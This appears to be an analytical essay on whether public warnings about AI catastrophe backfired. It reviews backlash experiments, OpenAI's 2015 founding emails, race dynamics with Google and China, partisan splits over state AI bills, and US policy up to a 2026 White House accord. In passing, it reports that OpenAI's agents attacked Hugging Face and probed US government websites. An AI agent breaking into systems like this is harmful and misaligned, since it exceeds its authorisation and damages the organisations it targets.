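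Corrections deal with facts, while a warning about AI also asks for a change of attitude. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, come closer to that case. They gave Americans evidence for or against gun control, a higher minimum wage and the death penalty, and measured their views before and after. They tested gun control on 2,122 people within two weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, when tempers were high. The other two experiments had 1,169 and 686 participants, according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which also gives the corrected results for the minimum wage:

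| View beforehand | Change in support after evidence for a rise | Change in support after evidence against a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | +0.86 | −0.02 |
| In between | +0.56 | −0.63 |
| In favour | +0.29 | −0.56 |

Both opponents and supporters moved towards the evidence. If challenging people's views had strengthened those views, opponents would have moved down in the first column and supporters up in the second. Opponents moved by about a quarter of the 3.4 points that separated the two groups when they saw no evidence.

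These averages could hide some people who moved away from the message. Guess and Coppock therefore compared the spread of people's answers, which should grow if a message pushes people in opposite directions. They found no detectable difference in the gun control experiment, but the check is weak. If four-fifths of an audience moved five points towards a message and one-fifth moved ten points away, a standard deviation of 25 points would rise only to about 25.7. A comparison between groups of 700, roughly the size in that experiment, would usually not detect this increase.

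One exception comes from experiments that Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues published in 2014 and 2015. People accepted corrections of myths about vaccines, but those most wary of vaccines then said they were less likely to vaccinate. The state legislators who became less supportive of childcare spending after reading a story are another exception, and a more worrying one for advocates because they were officials.

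None of these experiments concerned AI. The AI experiments on the public also found that warnings raised concern on average, and the two self-described experts who became less worried at Harvard are too few to change that finding. The greater concern for an advocate is that a warning will wear off or that other people's messages will drown it out. Nyhan gives the example of Barack Obama's birth certificate. Belief that Obama was born in the United States rose immediately after he released it in April 2011, but had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012. Nyhan attributes the decline to fading memories and to politicians who keep repeating claims their supporters like to hear, so he would put more effort into what party leaders say than into perfecting the correction.

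### Convinced of the danger and starting a company

A person can also accept a warning completely and do what its author least wanted. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, with a non-profit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. OpenAI announced its existence in December 2015. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit.

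In his email, Altman argues that AI will be enormously powerful, that nobody can prevent it, and that the people likely to build it first are the wrong ones, so better people should get there before them. A warning about catastrophe supports only the first of these claims. Altman supplied the others himself, and a listener can do the same when an advocate talks for an hour about the danger without discussing whether anyone can stop AI from being built.

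Even if every step of the argument is right, a founder who is more careful than Google could still increase the danger by making both laboratories hurry. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Google builds advanced AI alone and 10% if the more careful laboratory builds it alone. If both compete and each is equally likely to win, the risk would be 15% if neither hurried. If competition makes both hurry, and this adds six percentage points whoever wins, the risk is 21%, slightly higher than with Google alone.

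The fear that led the founders to create a new competitor also led them to try to restrain it. In June 2015 Altman suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter in favour of regulation, because he expected more people to support it then. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. In November, in an email that OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

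In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that quotes the post in full, interprets it as a retort to a man who had all but accused Altman of bringing about the end of humanity.

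That reading is a good reason not to take the remark literally. Altman was writing more than seven years after the decision, and an effective way to annoy a critic is to tell him that he helped cause what he fears. The emails from 2015 are better evidence because Altman wrote them at the time. The ones quoted here mention Google but not Yudkowsky, though the public has seen only the emails that came out through the lawsuit or that OpenAI chose to release. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* says that by the end of 2015 Altman and Musk had both met the philosopher Nick Bostrom and read *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about the danger of AI. Warnings had probably reached both men before they founded OpenAI. Ambitious people in Silicon Valley often found companies, so nobody can say whether the two would have founded an AI laboratory without those warnings.

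Musk twice responded to his alarm about AI by starting an AI company. Hagy (2023) described him and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity and racing each other to build a superintelligence that shared human interests. Earlier that year, thezvi had begged Musk in *AI #2* not to start another company in response to his alarm. But thezvi also mentioned Musk's complaint that ChatGPT was too "woke", so fear of catastrophe was not his only motive.

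Musk's worry in 2016 also differed from the one Yudkowsky is known for. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes him as saying that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship. It matters a great deal who owns the first advanced system if it obeys its owner, but if nobody can control it, the winner of the race loses along with everyone else. Warnings that dwell on how powerful AI will be may therefore encourage a race, while warnings about loss of control give competitors less reason to race. No known experiment has compared the two kinds of warning, though one would be easy to run.

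### The argument about China

American officials can apply Altman's reasoning to China instead of Google. They can also want to beat China without believing that AI threatens anyone's survival, because a lead in AI could bring money and military strength. A warning has backfired only if officials accept it and race because of it. Officials' speeches seldom show why they want to beat China.

Competition was a standard theme in American debate about AI before ChatGPT. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies three prominent frames for AI, which emphasize the economy, geopolitics or ethics. He compared about five million Twitter messages about AI from the public with messages from members of Congress who served between 2017 and early 2021. When the public talked more about AI, politicians later did too. But when he analyzed the frames separately,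 the public seemed to influence politicians only when it discussed the economy.

This evidence is about timing, and a news event could have prompted the public first and politicians a little later. Still, it gives little support to the idea that public alarm about AI was steering Congress in those years. Anyone could use the geopolitical frame, and extinction was not one of the three main frames.

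### How AI bills became partisan in the states

A warning can also fail when it becomes associated with one party and politicians in the other reject it without considering it. Jacobson and colleagues looked for early signs of such a division by surveying 129 state legislators in 44 states around the end of 2021 and following AI bills in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

Most legislators in both parties were cautious about AI. About 65% thought it better to start regulating it now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. But the parties disagreed about what to do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were 31 points less likely to favour giving the government more expertise in AI. Democrats were also much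 more likely to think that the risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits (65% to 29%).

Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. The six-point gap between the parties on ethical risks has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the real gap may be larger. The gap over formal regulation is large enough to be convincing even in a sample this small.

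All the bills that the researchers followed became law or amended an existing law, and the votes depended heavily on what the debate was about:

| Bill | Main requirement | What legislators argued about | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Open up software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Tell job applicants if AI will review their video interviews, and get their consent | Privacy and notice | Support from both parties |
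| Illinois, 2021 | Report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Racial bias, burdens on business | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Make insurers test their systems for discrimination | Racial discrimination | Party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Several risks, including bias and errors | Republicans divided |

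In Idaho, the Republican sponsor dropped a requirement that the software be free of bias after opponents denied that bias was a problem. He argued instead that people should at least be able to see inside the "black box". The bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if software led courts to release more people without bail, also helped his bill. In Colorado, insurers and civil rights groups took opposite sides on an insurance bill in 2021, and no academic testified. The next year, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one.

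Jacobson and colleagues call the choice of where to place a bill "subsystem shopping". An advocate can present the same technology as a matter of policing, schools, privacy or consumer protection, and each field has its own existing supporters and opponents. National security looks like the natural field for winning Republican support for limits on superintelligence, and a security frame did help in Britain, but some Republican legislators may hear a security warning as a case for faster development. In the survey, Republican legislators were the less worried group about military AI.

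The cases also suggest that warnings about extinction were not needed to divide the parties. Legislators split over race, business costs and the reach of government, which had separated the parties for decades. Jacobson and colleagues think the parties have moved further apart since 2022, as AI developers have learned to lobby together and proposals have become stricter. They also suspect that some of the early agreement was shallow, because Republicans may have accepted weak rules to prevent stricter ones, while Democrats saw those weak rules as a first step.

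### From Paris to the White House accord

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". His speech is the example people most often give of a backlash against warnings about AI. In the same year, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Party interest is a better explanation. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal that order, saying it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. These complaints were about Biden and speech, not predictions of extinction. Warnings may still have contributed indirectly. If they helped persuade Biden to act, they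 also helped make AI safety something his opponents would want to undo.

Another of Vance's arguments did concern who was giving the warnings. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This suspicion of a speaker with a vested interest is consistent with Kelman's work. Investors and smaller companies had been making the same case, so lobbying probably had some influence too. For listeners who shared this suspicion, the executives' support for the 2023 statement on extinction may have made the message less believable.

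Republicans did not all follow Vance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators had many reasons, including child safety and states' rights, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on catastrophe. It does show that opposition to AI regulation had not become a test of party loyalty.

The next shift came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. It also reported that within two days of Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace, Trump had rejected guardrails for AI and written that the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The essay more likely failed to persuade him than backfired, because he had opposed such rules since returning to office.

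Then his government took three steps in ten days:

- On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Beijing called this the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.
- On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".
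- On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

The summer's many AI incidents best explain the accord's timing. A channel for AI incidents is an obvious response to them, and in the week of the summit OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites. The companies' own preferences best explain the accord's form, since Altman and Amodei had already promised to admit outside evaluators and a voluntary agreement added little to that promise. Party interest may also have contributed, as Trump signed the accord five weeks before the congressional elections.

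Warnings probably supplied some of the content, since the idea of outside auditors and the word "superintelligence" both came from people who had been discussing catastrophe for years. But there is no good sign that Trump changed his mind about the danger. The day after his government announced the dialogue with China, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and on the day he signed the accord he promised not to stifle AI. Of the five outcomes that a message can affect, this case shows a change in action but apparently not in belief.

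The dialogue also doesn't show that the race with China had ended. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963. By the end of November 2026, the U.S. federal government still relied on voluntary promises for the most advanced models.

### Whether the alarm did more harm than good

People who think the warnings backfired can point to OpenAI. Without vivid accounts of what superintelligence could do, Altman and Musk might not have founded it, and Google might have faced less pressure to hurry. Critics can also argue that warnings from executives sounded self-serving, that Biden's support gave Republicans something to repeal, and that years of talk about extinction had produced little binding federal law by the time AI agents began breaking into real companies.

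Defenders of the warnings can reply that the technology was coming anyway, as Altman believed, and that an industry led by people who had never heard the arguments might have been worse. OpenAI at least wrote down in advance which abilities would require stricter safeguards. When the accidents came, officials and executives could use ideas that others had already worked out, such as outside evaluators. Yoshua Bengio knew the argument for years before events made it matter to him, and a government might respond the same way.

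Both accounts can be true, because the first is strongest for the years around 2015 and the second for 2026. On the evidence so far, the claim that warnings helped start the race is worth taking seriously, although one email and one sarcastic post can't show how much the warnings mattered. The claim that warnings turned Republicans against regulation is weaker, since Republicans already had familiar reasons to oppose it.

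Dated documents could settle part of the argument. Notes from DeepMind's first investors and OpenAI's founders might show what they planned before they read the warnings. Early drafts of the White House accord would show whether officials took its terms from safety researchers before July 2026 or from the companies afterwards. To find out whether warnings are becoming partisan, researchers could give legislators the same message from a Republican, a Democrat or a scientist, and see whether the two parties' views diverge.

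Asking officials how dangerous AI is would not detect the arms-race response, so researchers should also ask whether the United States ought to slow down if others do, or build superintelligence first. If a warning raised support for building first from 40% to 50%, detecting the change would take about 780 officials, half of whom had heard the warning. That is more than a tenth of all American state legislators, but about one in fifty of them answered the survey by Jacobson and colleagues.
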